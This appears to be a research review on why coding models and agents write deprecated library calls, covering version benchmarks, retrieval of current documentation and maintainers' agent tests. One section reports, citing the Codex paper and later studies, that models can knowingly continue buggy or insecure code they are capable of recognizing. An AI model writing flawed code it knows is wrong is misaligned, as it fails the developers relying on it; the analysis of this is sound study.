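The Qiskit paper does not report how many of the warnings occurred on each version, so it is impossible to recalculate the scores for 1.3. But there are good reasons to suspect that many occurred on 1.3. That version came shortly before a major release that removed many old features, some of which the maintainers had just deprecated. The models with the most warnings also tended to lose the most when their code for version 0.43 ran on 1.3 (the correlation across the 17 models is about 0.73). This correlation is only suggestive, because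 stronger models have more working code that can produce a warning.

Old calls in the models' own code cannot fully explain the results. Version 2.0 removed many features that 1.x had deprecated, so programs that depended on them should have failed there. Yet the programs GPT-5.4 wrote for 1.3 did much better on 2.0 than on 1.3. Either they used features that 1.3 lacked, or ordinary code triggered warnings inside 1.3 that no longer appeared in 2.0.

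If the second explanation is right, even a correct program could fail on 1.3. On tasks that run or simulate a circuit, the average success rate was 31.6% on version 0.43, 18.6% on 2.0 and 0.8% on 1.3. This supports the second explanation, because it would be odd for 17 different models to know almost nothing about the same release. Repairs aimed at 1.3 also mostly failed, although the models could see the error and read migration notes.

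Running known correct programs on version 1.3 would settle the question, but the paper reports no such check. Without one, the low scores are weak evidence that intermediate versions are especially hard for models.

### How much the request changes the code

Every prompt in the Qiskit study names a version, but its matrix gives another way to estimate the effect of naming one. If models adapt their code to the requested version, it should pass more often on that version than on the other two. Averaging over all three versions also removes most of the problem with 1.3, because each version then counts equally on both sides of the comparison. The differences below are calculated from unrounded figures.

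| Model | Passed on the requested version | Passed on the other versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.9% | 62.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 60.1% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 58.2% | 50.9% | 7.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 57.8% | 54.6% | 3.2 points |
| Kimi K2 | 49.6% | 47.8% | 1.8 points |
| Devstral 2 | 32.9% | 35.5% | −2.5 points |
| Average of all 17 | 40.9% | 39.2% | 1.8 points |

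The average difference is small, but the six best models all gained between 3 and 7 points. They evidently adjusted their code to the version in the prompt, while most of the weaker models hardly did. A difference of zero may mean that a model ignored the requested version, or that it wrote code that runs on all three versions.

These estimates roughly match the gains in VersionExec and those of the reasoning models in LibEvoBench. A version number in the prompt seems to improve a capable model's results by a few percentage points and a weak model's perhaps not at all. It is still worth including because adding it takes almost no effort.

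Models did worst on the newest releases in LibEvoBench, but most of the strongest models in the Qiskit study did best on the newest. The difference probably comes from what counts as a correct answer. LibEvoBench requires one particular function or its exact parameters, so a model has to know what changed. In the Qiskit study, any program that runs without a warning passes, so a model can pass on version 2.0 by using only calls that have not changed. Qwen3 32B, whose training data ended five months before version 2.0 came out, still passed 29% of the time on that version.

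The two studies also differ in whether they give the model existing code. LibEvoBench provides code from a project that already uses the right version, so the version number mostly repeats what the code implies. The Qiskit prompts contain no existing code, so the number is the only clue to the user's version. The number should therefore matter most for new files, short requests and projects whose old code no longer matches the installed library.

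Naming a version can help a model choose among calls it already associates with different releases, but it doesn't supply changes the model never learned, such as NumPy 2.4's removal of `interpolation`. The version number is more useful to a tool that can install that release and run the code. In GitChameleon 2.0, every prompt named the version, yet adding an error message from a test on that version still raised success by at least 11 points.

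## Lack of knowledge or misalignment

A model that writes `torch.lstsq` for a project on PyTorch 1.13, where the call no longer exists, may not have learned the replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Or it may be able to write the new call but still use the old one because similar code usually does. Documentation can supply the missing knowledge in the first case, while a clear instruction may be enough in the second.

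The second explanation, misalignment, is possible because predicting code and helping a developer are different tasks. A model trained on existing code learns what a programmer would probably have written next, including habits and mistakes, while a developer wants code that is right for the project. The same code usually satisfies both, but not when the existing code is outdated or wrong.

### The definition in the Codex paper

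In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) discussed this problem for Codex, an OpenAI model whose production version powered GitHub Copilot. They thought it more accurate to describe Codex as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to be helpful, with quotation marks because it is unclear whether such a model has intentions. They predicted that Codex would continue confused code with more confused code, even if it could do better.

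To make this testable, an appendix to the paper gives conditions under which a model is misaligned with its user's intentions. Suppose the model outputs B when the user would prefer A. It is misaligned if it is also capable of

- outputting A instead, and
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model that cannot produce A is merely incompetent.

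Chen and colleagues define "capable" to include abilities that a model does not normally show. A model qualifies if a better prompt or a little further training brings out the ability, provided that this draws on something the model already has. It also qualifies if it succeeds at another task that requires the ability. They concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

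The wording of the prompt therefore matters when testing API calls. A model that writes the replacement when told to "use current PyTorch" must have known the name, but a model given the documentation page may have copied it.

### Bugs in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 short Python problems and wrote subtly buggy solutions for 30 of them. They placed three solved problems before each task, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. One buggy function should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first is farther from the Sun than the second.

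Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt were buggy than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

Codex's results after correct examples show that it could write better code. The evidence for the other condition is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little further training would enable Codex to detect the instruction, but they did not test this. They also considered whether the bugs had merely disrupted the model's performance, which would be a lack of robustness rather than misalignment. They thought this unlikely because public code contains many similar bugs.

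Later work makes that alternative more plausible. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on unfinished code that contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of correct completions fell from 41–55% without the potential bug to 0.5–3.1% with it. The researchers inspected one model's failed completions and found that it often wrote the same continuation as it would have without the bug. In other cases it may have reacted to the bug but could not work around it, and neither kind of failure is imitation of bad code.

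Some bugs may also come from training rather than the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), 44% of the bugs that seven models wrote were identical to historical bugs.

Experiments with current coding agents provide stronger evidence. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from real C and C++ projects and had agents rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure (for example, missing an input size check). Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure, and all five models did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect was much smaller in a separate test with new web applications, where insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs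 by 3.4% compared with having no neighbors.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they attributed it to a similar passage elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These results come closer than the Codex experiment to meeting both conditions, because ordinary developers do not want security flaws and the agents could usually recognize the ones they had written. A request for a review directs attention to flaws, so the agents may not have noticed them while writing, but the definition requires only the ability to recognize them.

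Deprecated calls are harder to judge than security flaws because some developers need the old call.

### Four cases

The table applies the definition to four situations in which a model might write an old call.

| Situation | Call the developer needs | Can the model write it? | Can it tell which call the developer needs? | Likely explanation of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement came out after the cutoff | new | no | no | lack of knowledge |
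| The model knows the replacement but is continuing an old file | depends on the project | yes | only with a clue in the prompt | misalignment, if there was a clue |
| The prompt names a version | the one for that version | often unclear | yes, if it knows the library's history | mostly lack of knowledge |
| A legacy project needs the old call | old | yes | only with a clue in the prompt | misalignment, if the model used the new call despite a clue |

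The original Codex is a clear example of missing knowledge. OpenAI collected its training data in May 2020, and PyTorch introduced `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021, so Codex could not have learned the call from that data.

Sometimes a model knows the replacement for an API but not that the API is deprecated. For example, `np.trunc` is an old NumPy function, but NumPy deprecated `np.fix` in its favor only in version 2.5. A model with a training cutoff before that release can write `np.trunc` but has no way to know about the deprecation.

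Old files are the most disputed case. Most completions Wang and colleagues collected for up-to-date functions contained neither the old call nor its replacement. When the models wrote one of the two, they usually wrote the replacement, so they were capable of producing it. Their preference for the old call in outdated functions shows only that they responded to differences in the surrounding code, and old-looking code does not always run on an old library.

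Suppose two developers ask a model to complete the same function, one for a project on PyTorch 1.7 and the other for one on 1.13. The first needs `torch.lstsq`, and the second needs `torch.linalg.lstsq`. If the prompts contain only the function, they are identical, and the model cannot determine which call is needed.

This also exposes a weakness in the definition. If 70 of 100 developers who send that prompt need the new call and the other 30 need the old one, a model that always writes the old call fails 70 of them, while one that always writes the new call fails 30. The first model is clearly worse, but it is not misaligned under the definition's conditions because it cannot distinguish the two groups.

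A good test would have three steps:

1. Ask for a least-squares function in a new file, without naming the replacement, to see whether the model can write it correctly.
2. Show the model the old function together with a dependency file, once for PyTorch 1.7 and once for 1.13, and ask which call will run.
3. Give it the same two projects and ask it to complete the function.

If a model passes the first two steps and then writes `torch.lstsq` in both projects, it meets the definition of misalignment for the project on 1.13. If it fails the second step, it probably lacks knowledge of the versions. Sun and colleagues' separate request for a review resembles the second step.

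When the prompt names a version, the developer's need is clear, but the model may not have learned which call belongs to that release. Cipollone and colleagues found that models tried to adjust their answers to a named version but were right about as often as before. They concluded that the models lack version-specific knowledge. This is a reasonable reading, and it implies that most such failures come from incompetence rather than misalignment.

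Lack of knowledge would be a less likely explanation if a model correctly said that NumPy 2.4 has no `np.trapz` and then used `np.trapz` in code for that version. LibEvoBench tests whether models can recall parameters and whether they can use them in calls, so researchers could search its results for contradictions of this kind.

VersionExec could provide similar evidence. Le-Anh and colleagues removed every task for which GPT-5.4 wrote a single program that passed with both the old and the new library versions. If a model solves one of the remaining tasks for both versions, with different code for each, this shows that it can write both calls and choose the right one for each version.

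In a legacy project, the old call may be what the developer wants. Cipollone and colleagues note that large projects upgrade rarely and deliberately because of compatibility and the effort of migrating. If the prompt includes a `requirements.txt` that lists PyTorch 1.7, a model that can read the file but still writes `torch.linalg.lstsq` may well be misaligned.

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* points out that a library's version may appear only in a comment or a configuration file, or that a model may have to infer it from the calls the project already uses. In the latter case, old calls are the best available evidence that the library is old, so it is sensible for the model to keep using them.

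The same paper describes a user of Next.js, a framework for building websites, who wanted help with an error about a missing router. The project used Next.js 13's newer system for organizing pages, so the correct fix was to import `useRouter` from `next/navigation` instead of `next/router`. Claude 3.7 missed this clue and suggested various other fixes.

### When developers prefer consistency

The definition of misalignment depends on what the user wants, and a developer may well prefer code that matches the rest of the file. If so, a model that copies a working deprecated call is not misaligned.

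Many developers write down their coding preferences for AI assistants. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined 401 public repositories with rule files, which describe a project's conventions and constraints to an assistant. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) lists preferences including restricted APIs, compatibility with a particular version of Python, and a framework's conventions. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* cites a 2019 finding that maintainers merge contributions faster when the contributions' style matches the existing code.

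This is evidence that developers care about both consistency and versions. It does not show which they would choose if the consistent call were deprecated, and there seems to be no survey on this question. Whatever developers generally prefer, consistency is not a good reason to write a call that fails.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how closely agents follow existing code. They asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application and examined six choices, each with two working options, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. With no relevant code to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When all the relevant code used the other option, the agents used it too in 359 of 360 trials.

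The request included an instruction to follow the project's conventions, so this result shows obedience rather than misalignment by the agents. Also, none of the six choices involved a deprecated call.

Two of the agents also received a written rule to use the option missing from the existing code and to follow the rule over that code. They wrote working code with that option in 59 of 60 trials with the rule and in none of 60 without it. Current agents can therefore write either option and follow a stated preference between them. If this also holds for deprecated calls that they know how to replace, the main problem in old files may be that nobody has told the agent what the developer wants.

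The location of the existing code also mattered. Agents adopted an option in 96% of trials when three examples of it were in files for the same kind of data, but in only 4% when the examples were in files for another kind. A team that has migrated half of its project might therefore keep getting old calls in the other half.

Written rules also become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a team that switches from `print` to a logging library but forgets to update its instruction file. Claude Code typically mentioned the conflict in its final reply but used `print` anyway. The researchers added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation. With this sentence, the two agents tested across 40 projects went from following the file in most choices to following the code in nine out of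 ten.

That sentence would be a mistake for a team that wrote its instruction file to get rid of old calls. In both projects the file conflicts with the code, and only the developers know which is out of date.

### What training rewards

The definition compares a model's output with what the user wants, so a completion model can do exactly what its developers trained it to do, minimizing its training loss, and still meet every condition. Another objection is that it is unfair to call such a model misaligned. This is more convincing as a complaint about the word, which can suggest that the model has goals of its own. The definition doesn't require such goals, and "imitating old code" describes the fault more plainly.

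A more serious objection is that later training on instructions, human ratings and programming tasks changes the objective. Chen and colleagues themselves suggested further training on high-quality code and on programmers' ratings, as well as labeling the training data by quality so that users could request the best code. Labeling it by library version would be a natural extension.

Such training may not stop a model from imitating its prompt. According to the background section of *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), this training can change a model's behavior substantially without removing the earlier incentive to exploit predictive clues. This is a general claim about language models, not a measurement of deprecated calls.

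How later training affects a model's use of old API calls depends on what that training rewards. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* warns that training with automatic tests often gives a high reward to code that is correct but low in quality, which could include code with deprecated calls that still work.

The training tasks may also favor old libraries. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who build tasks from a project's history usually have to recreate the project as it was at the time. In a project recreated with PyTorch 1.7, only the old least-squares call would pass the tests. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) pinned library versions and disabled automatic upgrades to make results reproducible. Their training improved success by 7 to 20 percentage points when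 the test environment matched the training environment, but the models failed to generalize to a different one.

Qi and colleagues' own method recreates past tasks in an up-to-date copy of the project. Of its 900 tasks, 100 require an agent to replace an obsolete API with a specified one, so training on those 100 would directly reward using the new call. Four agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the updated projects, but this result doesn't show how training on the tasks would affect a model.

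Training can improve how models handle API changes. ReCode, a method cited by Lin and colleagues, rewarded a model for using updated APIs and substantially raised its success on a benchmark of such updates. No study seems to have compared the same commercial model's calls before and after its general training, so it is unknown whether that training has made deprecated calls more or less common.

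## Giving the model current documentation

A model can use a replacement call that was not in its training data if the prompt explains the call. Documentation retrieval automates this by searching a library's documentation for passages relevant to the request and adding them to the prompt before the model writes any code. The model's weights stay the same, so maintainers who change a call only have to update its documentation.

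Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*, gave an early statement of the idea. They argued that training on existing code can never cover functions that appear later, and that programmers handle unfamiliar functions by reading the manual. Their system has two parts. For a request n, a retriever gives every passage in the documentation D a similarity score and selects the few with the highest scores, D̂. A generator, which is an ordinary code model, then writes code c from the request and those passages. The probability of a given piece of code is approximately

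P(c | D, n) ≈ P(D̂ | D, n) × P(c | D̂, n).

The first factor depends on the search and the second on the model, so code can be wrong because the search missed the right page or because the model misused the page.

Zhou and colleagues tested models on writing commands in Bash, a language for giving a computer typed instructions. None of the commands in the test appeared in the training examples. With passages from the manuals, T5, a small Google model, named the right command in 30% of cases instead of 10%, and got the whole line right in 9.2% instead of 0.8%. Codex improved only from 8.9% to 9.3% on whole lines. When Codex was told which command to use, however, the manual raised its score from 22.4% to 32.4%, which suggests that the search for relevant passages had limited the earlier improvement.

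### From the documentation to the prompt

The first step is to split the documentation into passages, often one per function, and store them in an index. The index has to keep each release separate if the code must run on a particular one. An index of only the latest documentation would point a model writing code for NumPy 1.26 to `np.trapezoid`, which that release lacks.

Old pages are also useful for updating code. The page for a deprecated function often names the replacement and explains how it differs, as PyTorch's page for `torch.lstsq` did. Once maintainers remove the function, its page usually disappears from the newest documentation, so a search there for the old name may find nothing. Release notes and migration guides cover removed functions, so they belong in the index too.

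The second step is to form a query. The user's request can serve as the query, but it often describes a goal without naming the functions needed to achieve it. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a TensorFlow example in which the query described a neural network, and the top ten results contained only one of the six functions the program needed.

One system first has the model list the functions it would probably use, then tries to import each one from the library. If a function exists, the system searches for its exact name. If it doesn't, as with the invented `torch.nn.Concatenate`, the system searches for something with a similar meaning. The whole system made 85.3% more programs run than four simpler methods did on average, but that figure includes its later repair steps.

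The model's guess at the right API call can also be outdated. A model asked for a least-squares fit may well guess `torch.lstsq`, and searching the documentation for that guess then finds the page for the old call. This does no harm if the page has a deprecation notice that names the replacement.

The third step is ranking. BM25, a standard formula for searching by words, gives a passage a higher score when it shares more words with the query, and rare words count for more. A shared `lstsq` therefore matters much more than a shared `import`. Dense retrieval instead turns the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, q and d, and compares their directions:

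sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so this method can match "area under a curve" with `np.trapezoid` even if the two texts share no words.

The last step is to put the best passages in the prompt. For `np.percentile` on NumPy 2.4, the added text might look like this:

```python
# numpy 2.4: np.percentile(a, q, axis=None, ..., method='linear', ...)   <- signature
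# Compute the q-th percentile of the data.                                <- description
# np.percentile(x, 50, method='nearest')                                  <- example
```

Each line could keep a model from writing the removed `interpolation` parameter, but not equally well.

### Examples, signatures and descriptions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested this on four Python libraries that appear in fairly little public code: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. For each of 1,017 functions, they took an example from the documentation, removed the line that called the function, and asked four models to restore it. The prompt included the expected output, and an answer passed if the completed code produced it.

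Adding five documentation pages chosen by BM25 to the prompt raised the average success rate by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. For Ibis, which lets programs query many kinds of database in the same way, the success rate rose from 19% to 57%, and to 74% when the prompt contained only the right page. The gain was smaller for pandas, where the models already succeeded 56% of the time without documentation. That rate rose to 80% with five pages and 91% with the right page alone.

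These gains are close to an upper limit because the page for each function still contained the example that the researchers had turned into the task. A model with the right page could copy the missing line.

Chen and colleagues deleted one part of a page at a time to find out which parts mattered. Without the examples, the success rate of the strongest model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Much of this loss occurred because the search then found the right page for at most a third of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right page themselves, deleting its examples lowered the rate from 79–90% to 56–84%. Deleting the description made little difference, and deleting the parameter list helped slightly.

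The researchers also ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions, where the documentation page contained a different example from the one in the task. Documentation still helped a great deal. But four of the five models did 1 to 12 percentage points better when the researchers deleted the example, because models often copied details that did not fit the task. The fifth, which reasoned before answering, did slightly better with the example. In one case, adding four more examples with varied settings fixed the answer.

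The form of the query also affects which part of a documentation page is useful. When the task was a request in ordinary language, BM25 put the right Polars page in its top five only 31% of the time. Documentation still raised success from 21% to 43%, but only to 33% when the descriptions were removed, since they are the part of a page that most resembles such a request.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding about parameters. In its tests on cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft, a small model wrote valid calls 42% of the time without help, 53% with a description, and 87% with the function's name and its lists of required and optional arguments. The full page was about 13 times as long as those lists but raised the rate only to 89%. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the scoring. The researchers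 never ran the code. They counted a call as valid if its arguments fit the function's signature, so a signature supplied nearly everything the test required.

### What a model is missing

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separate the question of what information a model needs from the question of how it receives that information, which most tests combine. They compared releases of 21 Python libraries from before and after the end of 2023 and collected functions that maintainers had added or changed. For each function, they prepared a signature, examples, a description of how it works and its source code, then wrote tasks that required it.

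A task stayed in the benchmark for a given model only if that model failed it three times without documentation and a stronger model solved it with all the information. This left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions for the main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows its success rate when the prompt itself contained information about the right function.

| Information in the prompt | Success rate |
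|---|---|
| Description | 3.2% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples | 67.2% |
| Name, signature and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples were the best single kind of information for all six models in the study. Descriptions scored very low partly because the test accepts only code that calls one particular function, and a description of behavior may not include that function's exact name.

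Adding the signature to the examples raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% on functions that already existed but now take different parameters. On entirely new functions, success barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.1%. An example shows one correct call, but it may not use the parameter that changed, and a model that learned the old parameters can still add one of them. Documentation for a changed function should therefore include both an example and the full signature.

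The benchmark leaves out deprecated functions, so it does not test whether documentation stops a model from using an outdated call it learned in training. Its tasks also cover only functions the model could not use at all without documentation, so the average benefit across recent functions would be smaller than the reported figures.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on some of the functions and tested it on others. Training made the model better at using documentation for the new functions, raising success from 71.3% to as much as 85.3%, but the model still needed the documentation. Without it, success stayed at 2.3% or less.

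### Other pages in the prompt

In practice, the right page has to be found by search, which returns other pages along with it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the correct information with the top five search results, the success rate with everything included fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

They stress that the loss persists even when the search succeeds. On the 960 tasks where all four searches found the right function, the success rate was still 6.4 points lower than with the right information alone. The search may have returned only part of the information, or the other results may have distracted the model. But 6.4% of 960 is only about 60 tasks, out of a total loss of about 340. More than four-fifths of the loss was therefore on tasks where at least one search missed the function, so better search would probably help more than better use of its results.

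Chen and colleagues describe how a distracting page can mislead a model even when the search also finds the right one. One task needed the Polars function `starts_with`, but the search also returned `ends_with`, and the 32-billion-parameter model chose that. It solved the task when it had only the right page. Such confusion caused most of the failures in cases where the search had found the right page. However, documentation rarely turned a success into a failure. The same model lost about 4% of the tasks through retrieval and gained 45%.

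Deprecated calls are likely to cause such confusion because the old and new pages describe nearly the same function. A search for least squares in the PyTorch 1.9 documentation should return both `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and only the deprecation notice on the `torch.lstsq` page distinguishes them. None of these studies tested such pairs.

Errors within a documentation page can also lower a model's success. Chen and colleagues put wrong function names either in the examples or in the surrounding text. GPT-4o mini's success fell by 37% when a small error was in the examples, but by only 3% when it was in the text. If a maintainer updates a signature but leaves an old example below it, models will therefore probably follow the example.

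### Calls newer than the cutoff

*RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieval helps with API changes made after a model's training data ended. It used Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. The benchmark covers 588 API changes, 380 in Rust's standard libraries and 208 in 15 other popular packages. A model wrote a task for each change, with a solution and tests. Each task describes what the code should do without naming the function.

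On average, ten models solved 56.1% of the tasks about changes from before their cutoff and 32.5% of those about later changes. Retrieved documentation improved the second figure by 13.5%. The summary of the results does not make clear whether this means percentage points, but even if it does, the models would reach only about 46%, still below their score on earlier changes. Similarly, in GitChameleon 2.0, retrieved documentation raised the best models' scores by 6 to 10 points.

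Liang and colleagues say little about deprecation, which makes up 4.1% of their changes, or about 24 tasks. The success rate was lowest for functions whose behavior changed but whose signature did not, at 38.0%, compared with 65.8% for functions that had newly become official. Someone who looks up a function's parameters would not notice such a change in behavior.

### Deciding when to look

The simplest retrieval policy is to fetch documentation for every request, but poor search results can cause errors on requests the model would have handled correctly without them. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* measured this effect in 2024 on 622 tasks, using a search set up to find the right page only half the time. It classed API calls as rare if they had at most 10 uses in a large collection of public code, and as common if they had more than 100.

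| GPT-4o | Rare calls | Common calls |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 93.7% |
| Documentation every time | 47.9% | 54.6% |
| Documentation only when needed | 55.4% | 94.2% |

Always retrieving cost GPT-4o 39 points on common calls. For the last row, the researchers had the model write the call first and then retrieved documentation in two cases: if the function was missing from an index of real functions, or if the model seemed unsure of its name. They defined the model's confidence as the lowest probability it gave to any token in the name,

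confidence = minᵢ p(tokenᵢ),

and retrieved documentation when this was below 0.8. If a model gives `linalg` a probability of 0.35 and the following `lstsq` 0.4, its confidence is 0.35 and the software looks the function up. GPT-4o needed documentation for 51% of rare calls under this rule and for 3% of common ones.

The rule works well for functions that a model has rarely seen but badly for deprecated ones. In NumPy 2.5, `np.fix` is deprecated but still exists, so it passes the first check. It also appears in years of existing code, so the model's confidence is probably high and it passes the second check. The rule also misses a changed parameter such as `interpolation`, because the confidence score covers only the function's name. It would catch a removed call such as `np.trapz` if the index matches the installed release.

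Nothing prompts a model to look up a call that it treats as correct. Liang and colleagues show this with `first_chunk_mut`, a Rust method for taking the first few elements of a list, which became official in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of April 2024, wrote an older pattern that works but bypasses some of Rust's safety checks. It used the new method once the researchers told it about the change. They describe the method as official "well before" the cutoff, but the gap was about a month, so the training data may have included very little code that used it.

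Tools do not solve this problem if the model decides when to use them. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had web search for more than 16,000 questions about PyTorch and never used it. The alternative, which several maintainers now use, is to warn the model that its knowledge may be out of date.

### How documentation reaches coding agents

By 2026, library maintainers were writing documentation for coding agents as well as people. Google, for example, lists five ways to connect an agent to its material on the Gemini API. Most methods combine a few basic approaches, which differ in what prompts the agent to read the documentation and how well the documentation matches the installed release.

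| Route | When the agent reads it | Which version it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation server | when it sends a query | whatever the server holds, often the latest |
| Skill | when it judges the skill relevant | the one current when the user last updated the skill |
| Instruction file | at the start of every session | depends on who maintains the file |
| Documentation inside the package | when it opens the files | the installed one |

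A documentation server answers an agent's queries over a network, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. A skill is a folder of instructions, reference material and sometimes scripts. The agent sees a short summary of the skill and loads the rest if the task seems to need it.

`AGENTS.md` is the most common instruction file. It sits in a project's main folder, and agents read it before they start work. According to *How to Make AI Coding Agents Understand Your API Gateway* (nate, 2026), more than 60,000 public repositories had one by April 2026.

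Next.js, the framework for building websites, combines the last two routes. Since version 16.2, its package has included the full documentation, so an upgrade replaces both the code and the documentation. From version 16.3, the command that starts a development server also writes a short block into `AGENTS.md` if it detects a coding agent. The block is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and contains a warning that calls may differ from the agent's training data, along with instructions to read the relevant guide before writing code and to heed deprecation notices.

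This addresses cases where the model does not suspect that an API has changed. It also works well for old projects, because an agent working on version 16.2 gets the 16.2 documentation even after 16.4 comes out.

With the same release, Next.js withdrew its skills for general framework knowledge and the documentation tools on its MCP server. It kept skills for multi-step jobs, such as moving an application to a new caching system.

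Smaller maintainers have copied this approach. Zuplo, which makes software for managing traffic to web services, ships documentation in its package, suggests a three-sentence `AGENTS.md`, and offers seven skills and a server. It recommends starting with the packaged documentation, but reports no test of whether any of this improves the code models write.

Prompt warnings may be difficult to extend to every library. A large project can depend on hundreds of packages, and a warning for each would fill the prompt with text that is irrelevant to most tasks. A single instruction to check the installed documentation would be shorter, but it only helps with packages that include documentation.

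### The maintainers' own tests

Vercel, which develops Next.js, published the comparison behind these choices. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel tested an agent on Next.js 16 features missing from models' training data, such as the `'use cache'` directive and the `forbidden()` function. The company wrote the tasks itself and scored the code on whether it built, followed the style rules and passed tests.

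| Documentation available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of documentation files in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction raised its use above 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When told that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and sometimes overlooked the project. In the `'use cache'` task, it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file. It got both right when told to explore the project first.

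Vercel concludes that information always in the prompt works better than information an agent must decide to fetch. This is plausible, but the test changed more than one thing. `AGENTS.md` held an 8-kilobyte list of files, so the agent still had to open the right one. The list also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over what the model remembered, which could explain part of the difference.

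The sample is also small. Vercel gives no task count, but every success rate in its results is consistent with 19 tasks. If there were 19, the four rows represent 10, 10, 15 and 19 successes, and `AGENTS.md` beat the better skills setup by four tasks.

A later table, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers more models. In March 2026, the Next.js maintainers tested 12 model-agent combinations on 21 tasks.

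| Model and agent | Without documentation | With `AGENTS.md` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 57% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenCode | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 19% | 52% |
| Average of all 12 | 64% | 88% |

All 12 combinations improved, which makes this result much more convincing than the first test's. The size of the gain is less certain. According to a footnote, the table's last column shows additional tasks that passed with documentation. If that means the maintainers reran only the failed tasks, the score could not go down, and some tasks may have passed because the agent had another try.

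Extra attempts can raise pass rates considerably. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, from the maintainers of another web framework, gives each agent up to four attempts and reports both the first result and the best. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81% of the tasks on its first attempt and 94% within four, while GPT-5.4 went from 74% to 90%. The Nuxt evaluation uses different tasks and allows more attempts than the Next.js one, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much of the gain on Next.js could come from repetition.

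The Nuxt table also suggests that the need for documentation may vary with the model's age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the tasks on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97% and GPT-6 Astra 94%. Newer models are more capable, and their training data probably covers more recent releases. Nuxt does not compare results with and without documentation, so the table cannot show whether capability or newer training data matters more. A new release with unfamiliar calls could well lower the scores again.

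Google tested its Gemini skill on a larger set, the 117 requests described earlier. The skill lists the current models and development kits, gives basic sample code and links to the full documentation. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% (33 tasks) to 96.6% (113 tasks). According to Schmid and McDonald, the older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less, which they attribute to weaker reasoning.

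The test checks only which kit an answer uses, so the 96.6% measures how often the model used the new kit, not whether its code worked. The skill states which kit is current, so the test mostly measures whether a model follows that statement. The result is still useful because Google wanted to fix the model's choice of the wrong kit.

It is less clear why Google's skill worked so well when Vercel's did nothing by default. Google tested its skill with the system instructions from its own coding tool and gave the model only two tools, one to open a skill and one to fetch a web page. That setup leaves few ways to overlook the skill, whereas an agent in a full project has many other files to read and commands to run.

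Google later combined the skill with a documentation server. Nguyen (2026), in *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills*, reports a success rate of 96.3% and 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than with a plain prompt. The second figure sounds like a saving on every request, but it depends heavily on how many answers are correct. If the plain prompt succeeded 28.2% of the time, the number of tokens per request changed by a factor of

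0.37 × 0.963 / 0.282 ≈ 1.26.

Each request would then have used about a quarter more tokens, and the saving would come entirely from fewer wrong answers. Nguyen does not give the plain prompt's success rate, so this is only an illustration.

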